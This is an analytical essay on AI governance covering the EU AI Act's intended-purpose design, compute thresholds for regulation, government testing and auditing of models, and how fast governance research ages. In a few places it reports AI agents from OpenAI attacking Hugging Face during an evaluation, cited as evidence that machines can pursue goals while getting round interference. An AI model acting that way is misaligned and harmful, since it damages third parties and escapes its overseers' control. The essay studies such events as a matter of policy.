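A developer might have described a general chatbot as an assistant for writing and answering questions. Neither use was on the list, so the developer would only have had to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine.

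A manager at the bank pastes 200 job applications into the chatbot and asks for the ten best candidates. The applicants face at least as much risk as before, since nobody was required to test the chatbot for this task. But the developer never mentioned recruitment, so it was not the chatbot's intended purpose. The Commission had a term for unplanned uses, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but only providers of systems already classed as high-risk had to plan for it.

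The bank's own obligations were unclear. A user who changed the purpose of a high-risk system became its provider, but the chatbot was not a high-risk system, so this rule did not literally apply. A regulator might still have argued that the bank had put a new high-risk system into service under its own name. If that argument failed, nobody had to check the chatbot for bias. Otherwise the bank had to, although it had never seen the training data and could not inspect the model.

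A start-up that built a recruitment product on another company's language model would have had a similar difficulty. It would clearly have been the provider of a high-risk system, but the model's developer would have held most of the information the start-up needed. The Commission had noticed part of this problem, and the preamble to its proposal said that suppliers of "pre-trained models and data" should cooperate with providers "as appropriate", but the articles contained no such duty.

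The Commission called its main choices "future-proof". It could add uses to the high-risk list without a new law, but only within eight areas it had already named, such as employment, education and policing. Helping someone build a biological weapon fits none of these areas, and no reputable developer would state it as a purpose of its system.

### Warnings before ChatGPT

National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, took up the problem within months. On 29 November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's six-month presidency, circulated a revised draft of the law. The draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added an article on general-purpose AI. Under this article, such systems had no intended purpose, and selling or using one would not trigger any of the law's requirements.

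Slovenia had applied the premise consistently, since a law that grades AI systems by purpose cannot grade one that has no set purpose. *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), by the think tank Open Future, quotes the draft's examples of general functions, which include question answering and translation. The exemption would therefore have suited ChatGPT well, which OpenAI released a year and a day later.

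France held the presidency next. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), the French draft of 13 May 2022 deleted the exemption and placed some of the high-risk duties on general systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems". The Council of the EU (2022) also wanted developers of all general-purpose systems, including open-source ones, to help the "final providers" who built products from them.

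The French draft came closer to a solution, but it still treated a general system mainly as a component, like a speech recogniser that another company builds into a car. Millions of people used ChatGPT directly, so there was often no other company to act as the final provider.

In March 2022 the law professor Lilian Edwards argued in a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute that the European Commission had borrowed the idea of a single manufacturer from product law, although many parties handle an AI system. In a September 2022 paper for the Centre for European Policy Studies, Alex Engler and Andrea Renda examined how responsibility is divided among these parties. According to *Design of a Quality Management System* (2024), the Future of Life Institute recommended in 2022 that general-purpose systems face the same rules as high-risk ones.

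These warnings show that the problem was foreseeable from the text of the proposal and from models like GPT-3, which was almost a year old when the Commission published the proposal, but not that the solution was obvious. The Future of Life Institute's remedy would have covered the chatbot, but the high-risk requirements referred to a purpose. For example, training data had to be representative "in view of the intended purpose", and tests did not need to go beyond it. A developer cannot easily decide whom its data should represent if the model might both rank applicants in Portugal and explain tax law in Finland.

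### Separate duties for models

The repair took several steps, and ChatGPT appeared in the middle of them.

| Date | Event | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft | Exempt |
| May 2022 | French draft | Some high-risk duties |
| 30 November 2022 | Release of ChatGPT | |
| December 2022 | Council's negotiating position | Some high-risk duties, with details to follow |
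| June 2023 | Parliament's negotiating position | Separate duties for "foundation models" |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Separate duties for two classes of model |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | Model duties not yet applicable |
| August 2025 | Model duties begin | |
| August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers begin | |

The Council adopted its position six days after ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT had little influence on it. The larger change came in 2023, amid public alarm about AI. Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of large models, while in November France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European start-ups.

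The Commission's first draft of the AI Act did not cover general-purpose models, according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026). The negotiators later settled on rules for models as well as systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product around it, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. The presidency of the Council of the EU told governments that the new rules for models needed a central supervisor, the AI Office, whereas national authorities would supervise AI systems.

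According to *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024), the final definition of a general-purpose model covers models that learn from a large amount of data by self-supervision (for example, by predicting the next word), show significant generality, and can competently perform many distinct tasks. These criteria have little to do with a model's purpose.

Developers of these models must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, its developer must also test it against deliberate misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*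 (2026) notes that open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation unless they pose systemic risk.

Under the final Act, a company such as the bank that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool also becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's developer must then supply information and reasonable technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. That exception is generous to developers, since a sentence in the terms of use may be enough, and it could again leave the bank with duties it can't perform.

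### The later rules took effect first

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Three weeks earlier, the Commission had published a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it.

A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Within a month it had sent two sets of formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more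 than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The high-risk rules from the original EU AI Act proposal have been delayed. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the duties for hiring, credit and policing systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It moved the duties for AI in products such as toys and medical devices to 2 August 2028. Technical standards were not ready, and countries had been slow to set up their authorities, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

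The rules that the Commission designed for the hiring tool will therefore have taken more than six and a half years to come into effect. Even then, they will not cover a program already on the market unless its design changes significantly. The delay had administrative causes, so it is not evidence against grading by use. It does show a practical drawback, since requirements for so many kinds of product depend on detailed standards and on authorities in 27 countries.

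### Did use-based regulation fail?

Large language models arguably overtook these rules. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) identifies purpose as a foundation of the draft EU AI Act, and general-purpose systems as a possible exception to it. Those systems then became the most widely used AI products. Some of their worst dangers also come from what a model can do, regardless of what its developer intended. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they were taking part in an evaluation and not serving any customer, so a list of high-risk uses would not have helped.

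The other reading is that grading AI systems by their use still works for most harms and only needed a second layer of rules. The same model can write a birthday poem and rank job applicants, but only the ranking can keep somebody from getting a job. A developer cannot test its model for every decision employers might make with it, so somebody has to check the particular use.

Lawmakers have kept the approach. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that the four levels of risk remain and that the Omnibus left the core requirements unchanged. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It is easy to apply to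 an app sold for making such images, but harder to apply to a general image generator that may be able to make them although nobody sells it for that.

The second reading is more convincing for hiring, credit and policing, where the premise held for specialised products and the harm depends on the decision being made. Its description of the model rules as a small addition is less convincing. Those rules have a different supervisor, cover different dangers and rely on tests of a model's abilities, so they are closer to a second law. The use-based rules remain largely untested because the main high-risk duties have not begun. They will not settle every case, because their criteria are often abstract and leave part of the risk assessment to the companies involved, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

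Some systems may fall between the two sets of rules. ESM3, for example, generates protein designs, and such a model might make it easier to develop a biological weapon. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that developers should have to manage this danger, for instance by restricting access, but finds that the Act's wording and the Commission's guidelines seem to exclude ESM3 from the systemic-risk class. A model that works only with proteins may not be general enough for rules written with chatbots in mind, and protein design is not on the list of high-risk uses either.

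## Which earlier governance work gained from the change?

The EU's test for systemic risk relies on training compute, which governance researchers had been studying since 2018. Around the same time, other researchers proposed that governments measure what AI systems can do and that outsiders check developers' claims about them. These proposals also became more useful as language models grew.

None of this work depended much on how an AI system is designed. A Go program and a chatbot both need chips, and anyone who wants to know what either can do must test it or trust the company that built it. Researchers who expected a different kind of AI could therefore still study the inputs and institutions that mattered. Scaling also helped them by making the best models so expensive that only a few companies could build them.

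### Counting the operations in a training run

Amodei and Hernandez published "AI and Compute" in May 2018. OpenAI's page *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* now carries the analysis and explains their method. When a paper described a network fully, they counted its additions and multiplications. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the days of training, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their capacity. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, the two methods differed by only 7%.

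OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. The estimates were meant to be right within a factor of two or three, which was accurate enough for growth that large. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes the paper's comparison with Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. A doubling every 18 months, as under Moore's law, would have produced only 12-fold growth.

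A simple rule gives a similar estimate for language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. A model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens therefore needs about

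*C* = 6*ND*

operations. For a model at the level of GPT-4, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives rough figures of 10^12 parameters and 10^13 tokens. The rule gives 6 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is six times the EU's threshold of 10^25, and 60% of the 10^26 in President Biden's 2023 executive order. By the same rule GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10^23, roughly a thirtieth of the EU's threshold.

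If the GPT-4 estimate is wrong by up to a factor of two, the true figure lies between 3 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26. The model would clearly be above the European threshold, but an outsider could not tell whether it was above the American one.

### How good was the forecast?

Amodei and Hernandez first reported a doubling time of 3.5 months, which OpenAI later revised to 3.4. They admitted that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop soon.

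Training compute kept growing, though more slowly than previously measured. From 2012 to 2022, its doubling time was 5.7 months, based on a larger sample of systems. On a page updated on 5 November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or doubled about every five months.

The premise that training compute would keep growing very fast was correct, although the rate OpenAI reported in 2018 proved too high. Anyone who had extended that rate, tenfold a year, from 2020 to 2026 would have expected training runs 64 times larger than the actual ones. Still, growth of fivefold a year over those six years is an increase of more than 15,000-fold, and few people outside the field planned for anything like it.

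The forecast did well given that it was based on other kinds of AI, which recognised images, translated sentences or played games, before GPT-2 existed. But it covers only how much computation developers would use, so compute could still be a poor basis for a law even if the forecast is entirely right.

### Chips as a point of control

Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published two months before OpenAI's analysis, suggested that governments could influence AI through its hardware. Chip production is more centralised than software or data and easier for officials to monitor. Hwang expected export controls and trade policy to play a significant role, and the later American restrictions on chip sales to China supported his prediction.

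Some of his reasoning was based on the AI of 2018. He thought that self-play (the method AlphaGo Zero used) and training in simulated worlds would let computing power replace data, but language models needed enormous amounts of both.

Hwang also warned that hardware might not remain a good point of control, because machines would need less computation if they learned to generalise from very few examples or to transfer knowledge from one subject to another. GPT-3 did both, but only because OpenAI had trained a much larger network on much more text, which required more chips.

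*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) developed the case for controlling AI through chips. People can detect large collections of chips, count them and refuse to sell them, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. None of this is true of an algorithm, which anyone can copy.

The largest AI data centres have become easier to find as they have grown. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the power requirements of the leading machines doubled every 13 months. The largest data centres now use nearly a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, so they are hard to keep secret.

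### From a measurement to a legal threshold

Biden's order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order also covered some large computing clusters, whatever their owners did with them, as Fenwick points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. The reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked the order, but California's 2025 law uses the same figure to define the models it covers.

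The lawyers and economists who drafted such rules needed a way to exclude the great majority of AI systems and pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Training compute is practical for this because a developer knows the amount before the model exists, and a regulator can apply a threshold without testing anything. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call the thresholds imperfect but one of the key tools available, and do not consider them sufficient by themselves.

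*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) found no justification for the European threshold of 10^25 operations or the American one of 10^26 in the policies that used them. At the time, no model in use exceeded the American threshold and only a handful would have exceeded the European one, so governments had chosen the numbers for dangers they expected from later models. Hooker doubted that they could predict those dangers, because researchers had a poor record of forecasting which abilities appear at which scale.

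### Better algorithms and smaller models

Hooker called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", mainly because developers keep learning to do more with less compute by selecting better training data and fine-tuning models to follow instructions. One of her examples is Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters that easily outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion. Hooker ran a research laboratory at Cohere, which made Aya 23 and had a commercial interest in showing that small models could be good.

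The example is sound, but BLOOM came out two years before Aya 23. It therefore shows that the same amount of compute produces more capable models in later years, not that compute is a bad guide to the best models of any one year. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes this reply, noting that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

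DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is a harder case for defenders of the thresholds. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the parameters in use count towards the operations, so the rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. V3 was better than the original GPT-4 on most tests, with perhaps a twentieth of the compute. A regulator who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP and place the model well above the threshold, which supports Hooker's complaint that the rules did not specify clearly enough how to count operations.

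Developers can also start from an existing model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. A small model trained on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation, may also become nearly as capable while staying under the threshold. The AI Act partly addresses this because, as Fenwick notes, it also lets regulators classify a model by other evidence, such as benchmarks. But then someone has to test the model, so the threshold no longer saves that work.

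According to Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, thresholds also give companies another reason to economise on compute. This is true, but the effect is probably small, because a company that spends $100 million on a training run already has a strong reason to make it cheaper.

Meanwhile, as training compute grows, more models exceed any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it rises from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 17 months. A fixed threshold can therefore cover dozens of models that no longer deserve attention while missing an efficient one that does.

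Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts each year to cover a certain percentage of new models, and a risk index built from several measures of performance. The moving threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable. However, a model does not become safer when its competitors overtake it, so this approach suits a regulator with limited staff better than a regulator worried about a particular ability.

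### Computation after training

Ord's criticism concerns inference, the computation a model does when somebody uses it. A model that reasons for longer before answering can solve harder problems without more training. This was already true of AlphaGo Zero, the last system in OpenAI's 2018 trend. Ord reports that its network alone reached a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional, while the same network reached 5,185 when it also searched through possible moves.

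His rule of thumb for language models is that multiplying inference compute by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying the compute for pre-training, the initial training on text, by 10^0.7, or about five. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with nearly 10^27, even though its training compute is far below both legal thresholds.

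This is an upper estimate of the problem for most uses. Extra inference helps most when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and many methods stop improving after a certain amount of computation. Extra inference is also expensive, so a user could afford it for only a few important tasks. Those few tasks could still cause harm if one of them is finding a way into a bank's computers.

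Adding inference to the legal total would be awkward, because a model would be above or below the threshold depending on how somebody used it. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose developers have trained them to benefit from long reasoning. This would cover DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model built on V3, which the EU's threshold would miss. He concedes that this is more complicated and leaves more room for argument about which models it covers.

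Ord also thought pre-training might have stalled around GPT-4's size. Epoch AI's average of fivefold growth since 2020 shows little sign of a stall, though a six-year average could hide a recent slowdown.

### Training in many places at once

A developer might also spread a training run over several sites. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that such a network could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts and support runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP. An inspector who watched only the largest single data centre would underestimate the size of the run.

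The legal thresholds count operations wherever they take place, so a developer would still have to report a training run distributed across several sites. Distribution mainly helps developers who are dishonest about their runs. Even then, the networks that Epoch AI describes need several gigawatts and extremely fast connections between sites, and only a very large organisation could build one.

Volunteers or small companies that pool scattered computers are harder to find, but so far they have trained much smaller models. In November 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect finished training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the EU's threshold. If algorithms keep improving, a run of this size may eventually be enough to produce something harmful.

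Heim and Koessler say regulators can use both compute and capability thresholds, so they consider it misguided to ask which is better. Regulators can use compute to decide which models to examine first, but they have to test those models to learn what they do.

### Governments learn to test

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it asked governments to measure the progress of AI systems and track their effects on society. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) turned this request into a detailed proposal. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the paper, had also worked on the GPT-2 announcement.

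Whittlestone and Clark took the testing of face recognition as their model. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades found that several companies' products performed differently depending on a person's gender and skin type. In 2019 NIST, the American standards agency, tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found large differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run tests like these continuously and to build permanent teams that understood the results. They also wanted governments to track published research, popular benchmarks, and the data and compute behind new systems.

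Whittlestone and Clark's proposal works as well for a chatbot as for a camera. Its weakness was its reliance on public information. They suggested, for example, that a sudden increase in papers on AI for hacking might prompt a government to spend more on defence. By 2026, counting papers would have revealed little about how well Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could hack, since neither company published how it had trained them.

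A footnote also limits governments to what an ordinary customer could learn, ruling out privileged access to a company's secrets. In practice, governments went further. In August 2024 the new American safety institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before release. Its British counterpart tested GPT-6 Astra before release with the safeguards against hacking switched off. Customers could not have switched off those safeguards, and their tests would have come too late to affect the release.

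Whittlestone and Clark made three predictions about what would happen if governments did not build this capacity:

- Companies would release harmful systems that governments lacked the tools to deal with.
- Surprising releases would lead to hurried and uninformed laws.
- Private money would pay for measurement, and the results would serve narrow commercial interests.

The second prediction fits 2023 fairly well. ChatGPT surprised lawmakers, and the EU had to write its rules for general-purpose models in the middle of negotiations, though it would be unfair to call the lawmakers uninformed. The third prediction is only partly right. Non-profits such as METR and Epoch AI produce many of the measurements that governments use, but OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, and then reported its own models' scores on it.

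Testing before release still depends largely on companies' cooperation. As late as August 2026, *The Closing Window* was asking governments to mandate reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and to protect employees who report dangers. Its warning that officials might not know a dangerous model existed is most plausible for models a company uses only internally. Ord noted in 2025 that the EU's rules required oversight only once a developer deployed a model, so a company could build much more capable systems for its own research without anyone outside knowing.

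### Making developers' claims checkable

Two months after the GPT-2 announcement, researchers met to discuss how outsiders could check AI developers' claims about their own work. The meeting led to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which had 59 contributors. By then, more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, but the public had no good way to find out whether the organisations followed their principles. Brundage and colleagues contrasted this with aviation, where passengers rely on inspectors, laws and technical standards rather than the manufacturer's publicity.

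"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) defined a claim as verifiable if it could be false and people could offer evidence for or against it. "We care about safety" is not verifiable in this sense, but "an outside team spent a month trying to make the model help with a cyber attack" is. The report's ten recommendations fared very differently.

| Recommendation in 2020 | Position in late 2026 |
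|---|---|
| Study how to organise and fund outside audits | Outsiders test leading models, mostly by agreement with the developer |
| Run red-team exercises | Normal practice at leading developers, and a legal duty in the EU for models with systemic risk |
| Pay outsiders who find bias or safety problems | OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some safety flaws, but rewards for finding bias are rare |
| Share information about incidents | A public database exists, and the EU and California require some reports |
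| Measure the compute of one project in detail | Leading developers publish less about compute than in 2020 |
| Give academics more computing power | Britain and the United States have programmes, but companies are further ahead |
| Develop audit trails, interpretability, privacy tools and secure hardware (four recommendations) | Research continues, but outsiders can seldom rely on the results to check a claim |

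In a red-team exercise, people attack a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Few AI developers had the expertise to run one in 2020. Three years later, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before its release. Red teaming spread quickly partly because it suits developers, who learn about embarrassing faults in private and can decide what to publish.

Audits are more demanding because an auditor compares a company's conduct with a standard and may conclude that the company failed to meet it. Brundage and colleagues expected auditors to need confidential access and did not know who should pay for audits. They asked only for a task force to study the question. One arrangement they described was an independent body with government power to impose penalties, which the EU now has through the Commission's enforcement powers. Most other outside testers still cannot impose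 penalties.

Brundage and colleagues also explained why companies would report too few incidents. A company that reports one suffers the bad publicity, while everyone else benefits from the lesson. The events of 2026 support this explanation. In late July, Anthropic disclosed breaches dating back as far as April, and the public first heard of the attack by OpenAI's agents from its victim, Hugging Face. They had suggested that a neutral organisation collect reports and remove the company's name. That could work for near misses, but not for an attack whose victim can investigate and disclose it.

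Developers now disclose less about training compute. OpenAI published the figure for GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld it for GPT-4 in 2023. Anyone applying the rule of six to a leading American model must now usually guess both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. The public therefore cannot easily check whether a model exceeds a legal threshold for training compute.

The technical recommendations progressed more slowly because they need inventions as well as agreement. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) still lists verifiable audits, tamper-proof hardware and ways to confirm what a group of chips has been computing as unsolved. A company can already invite auditors, but it cannot yet prove to a distrustful rival that its data centre is not training a forbidden model.

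Several of the 59 contributors later worked on the institutions they had recommended. Elizabeth Barnes founded METR, Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the British institute, and Logan Graham led a red team at Anthropic. The spread of audits and red teaming is therefore better evidence of the group's influence than of its ability to predict what others would do.

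## How quickly does governance research go out of date?

Governance researchers have often expected their own work to go out of date. Dafoe called the subject "rapidly evolving" in his 2018 agenda and promised updates, and *Advanced AI Governance* predicted that it would be outdated "before long". Neither estimated how long that would take.

For eleven works published between 2014 and 2023, events typically put an important premise to a decisive test about three and a half years after publication. This figure is rough, since other reasonable choices of premise or event would change it a great deal. Nobody appears to have measured directly how fast AI governance research becomes obsolete.

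### Eleven premises and their tests

For each work, the table lists one important premise and the number of calendar months from publication to the event that best supports the verdict as of late 2026.

| Work | Published | Premise | Test | Months | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | July 2014 | A machine will pursue its goal over long periods and get round interference | Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | 144 | Returned |
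| Yudkowsky on fire alarms | October 2017 | No event will make it respectable to sound the alarm | Statement on extinction, May 2023 | 67 | Failed |
| Hwang on computing power | March 2018 | Governments can influence AI through chips | American limits on chip sales, October 2022 | 55 | Held |
| Dafoe's agenda | August 2018 | AI systems will stay narrow for some time | GPT-2, February 2019 | 6 | Failed |
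| Drexler on AI services | January 2019 | Each service will have its own specialised system | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 46 | Failed |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement | February 2019 | Serious misuse is imminent | No strong evidence of misuse, November 2019 | 9 | Early |
| Crootof on publication norms | October 2019 | AI researchers publish by default | GPT-4 report, March 2023 | 41 | Failed |
| Brundage and colleagues on verifiable claims | April 2020 | The public cannot rely on developers' own accounts | GPT-4 report, March 2023 | 35 | Held |
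| Fitzgerald and colleagues' survey | December 2020 | Existing AGI projects show who will lead | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 49 | Failed |
| European Commission's AI Act proposal | April 2021 | An AI system has an intended purpose | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 19 | Failed |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini on language agents | May 2023 | An agent's goals are written in readable text | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | 16 | Failed |

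The median time until a premise was tested is 41 months, and the range is 6 to 144 months. The median is also 41 months for the seven premises that failed. For a premise that held, the figure measures only the time until the test, not how quickly the premise went out of date.

Six of the eleven tests took place between October 2022 and May 2023. Most of the premises held until a few events tested several of them at once, so the number of months depends largely on how long before ChatGPT the work came out. These figures therefore do not describe a half-life, which would imply steady decay.

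### How much the result depends on the choices

The sample is small, with only eleven works, and was chosen with hindsight. Each work had to contain an important premise that a later event had tested. A random sample of governance papers would include many on narrower subjects, whose premises no dramatic event has confirmed or refuted.

The results depend as much on which premise is tested as on which work is chosen. Dafoe's agenda fails after six months if judged on the premise that AI would stay narrow, but his point about unused stocks of digitised text held. Crootof also assumed that a laboratory might withhold research because it was dangerous. If her row used that premise, with Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the test, it would read "78 months, returned".

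The table leaves out premises that have not yet been tested, so its median is too low. The 2013 model of an AI race assumed that the contest ends when one team builds the first AI, and thirteen years later this has not happened. Adding the model as a twelfth work, with a longer waiting time than any other, would raise the median to 43.5 months. Among recent works, a premise from May 2023 that has already failed must have done so within about three and a half years, so its short time is weak evidence that research now ages faster.

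The dates of the tests are also open to dispute. GPT-3 already combined many services in one model by May 2020, and using that date would shorten Drexler's time from 46 months to 16. OpenAI kept GPT-3's parameters private when it began selling access in June 2020, and using that date would shorten Crootof's time from 41 months to 8. The Slovenian draft of November 2021 already described general-purpose systems as a problem for the AI Act, and using that date would shorten the Commission's time from 19 months to 7. With these three changes, the median falls from 41 months to 16.

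The time in Yudkowsky's row could instead be longer. A defender could argue that the extinction statement never called AGI imminent and that his premise survived it. The premise might then have held until September 2026, when the heads of leading companies called for a slower pace, or it might still hold.

The verdicts also depend on when they are made. At the end of 2023, Bostrom's premise appeared to have failed, while the survey of AGI projects looked sound because OpenAI and Google's DeepMind were two of its four largest projects. GPT-4 would have been the natural test of both, coming 104 months after Bostrom's premise was published and 27 months after the survey was. The premise about language agents was only seven months old and untested.

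| | End of 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Works tested | 10 | 11 |
| Median months | 38 | 41 |
| Range in months | 6 to 104 | 6 to 144 |
| Failed | 6 | 7 |
| Held | 3 | 2 |
| Early | 1 | 1 |
| Returned | 0 | 1 |

The median hardly changes, but two of the ten earlier verdicts reversed in less than three years. Bostrom's account of goal-directed behaviour looked wrong in 2023 but no longer does, while the list of projects has gone from looking right to looking wrong.

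### Indirect measures of ageing

In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) calculated how old cited works were, on average, when they were cited in about 300,000 papers posted on a preprint server from 2013 to 2022. The average fell from 10.9 years to 6.2 in natural language processing, the field that produced language models, but rose in four of the seven fields they examined outside computer science. In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) found that about 62% of the works cited in natural language processing came from the five years before publication.

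Researchers in a fast-growing field may cite mostly recent work even if all the older work is still sound. By Nguyen and Eger's count, the number of natural language processing papers grew about 32-fold in nine years, doubling roughly every 22 months. If researchers chose references at random from a literature growing at that rate, half of their references would be less than two years old.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, doubt that growth explains the trend, because the trend persists after they correct for the number of papers. But they correct by dividing citation age by the logarithm of that number, which is a poor way to remove the effect of growth because it lowers the result in exactly the years when a field publishes most.

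In one comparison of fields, the average citation age is 9.6 years in machine learning, 10.7 in political science and 14.9 in history. AI governance draws on the first two, whose averages differ by only about a year, so the comparison gives little reason to expect its policy research to age much more slowly than its technical research.

Policymakers use little of the research that is published, and they use it late. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, found that policy documents had cited only 3.9% of more than 18 million publications from 2010 to 2019. *Overton* (2022), an analysis of a large database of policy documents, found that the research cited in those documents between 2000 and 2020 was about ten years old on average. Ten of the eleven premises in the table met their test sooner than that. Documents about AI may well cite newer research, since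 the ten-year average covers every subject and uses data from before ChatGPT.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, compared the language models tested in 18,574 papers with the best model available at the time of testing. They used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The median paper used models 10.45 points below the best one. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released nine months earlier.

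That gap may be an overestimate, because most papers do not say when their tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a ranked model, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The gap may also be smaller in these papers because careful researchers are more likely both to report dates and to choose good models. Either way, the tested models already trailed the best ones before any delay in publication.

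*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the average time from a model's release to a study's publication rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 months in spring 2026. Researchers switched to newer models over that period, but too slowly to stop the lag from growing. If they had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, it would have reached about 33 months. A policy document that cites a typical medical study two years after publication therefore relies on results from a model about three and a half years old.

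A governance paper can be current but still neglect the problems people have with AI. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or copyright.

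These percentages come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, which can miss a paper that discusses such a subject only in its main text. Strauss and colleagues also count technical safety work as governance research, so their sample differs from the works in the table. Still, they offer a plausible reason for the gap that faster publishing would not address, since only the companies can see how people use their products.

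### Which kinds of work last longest?

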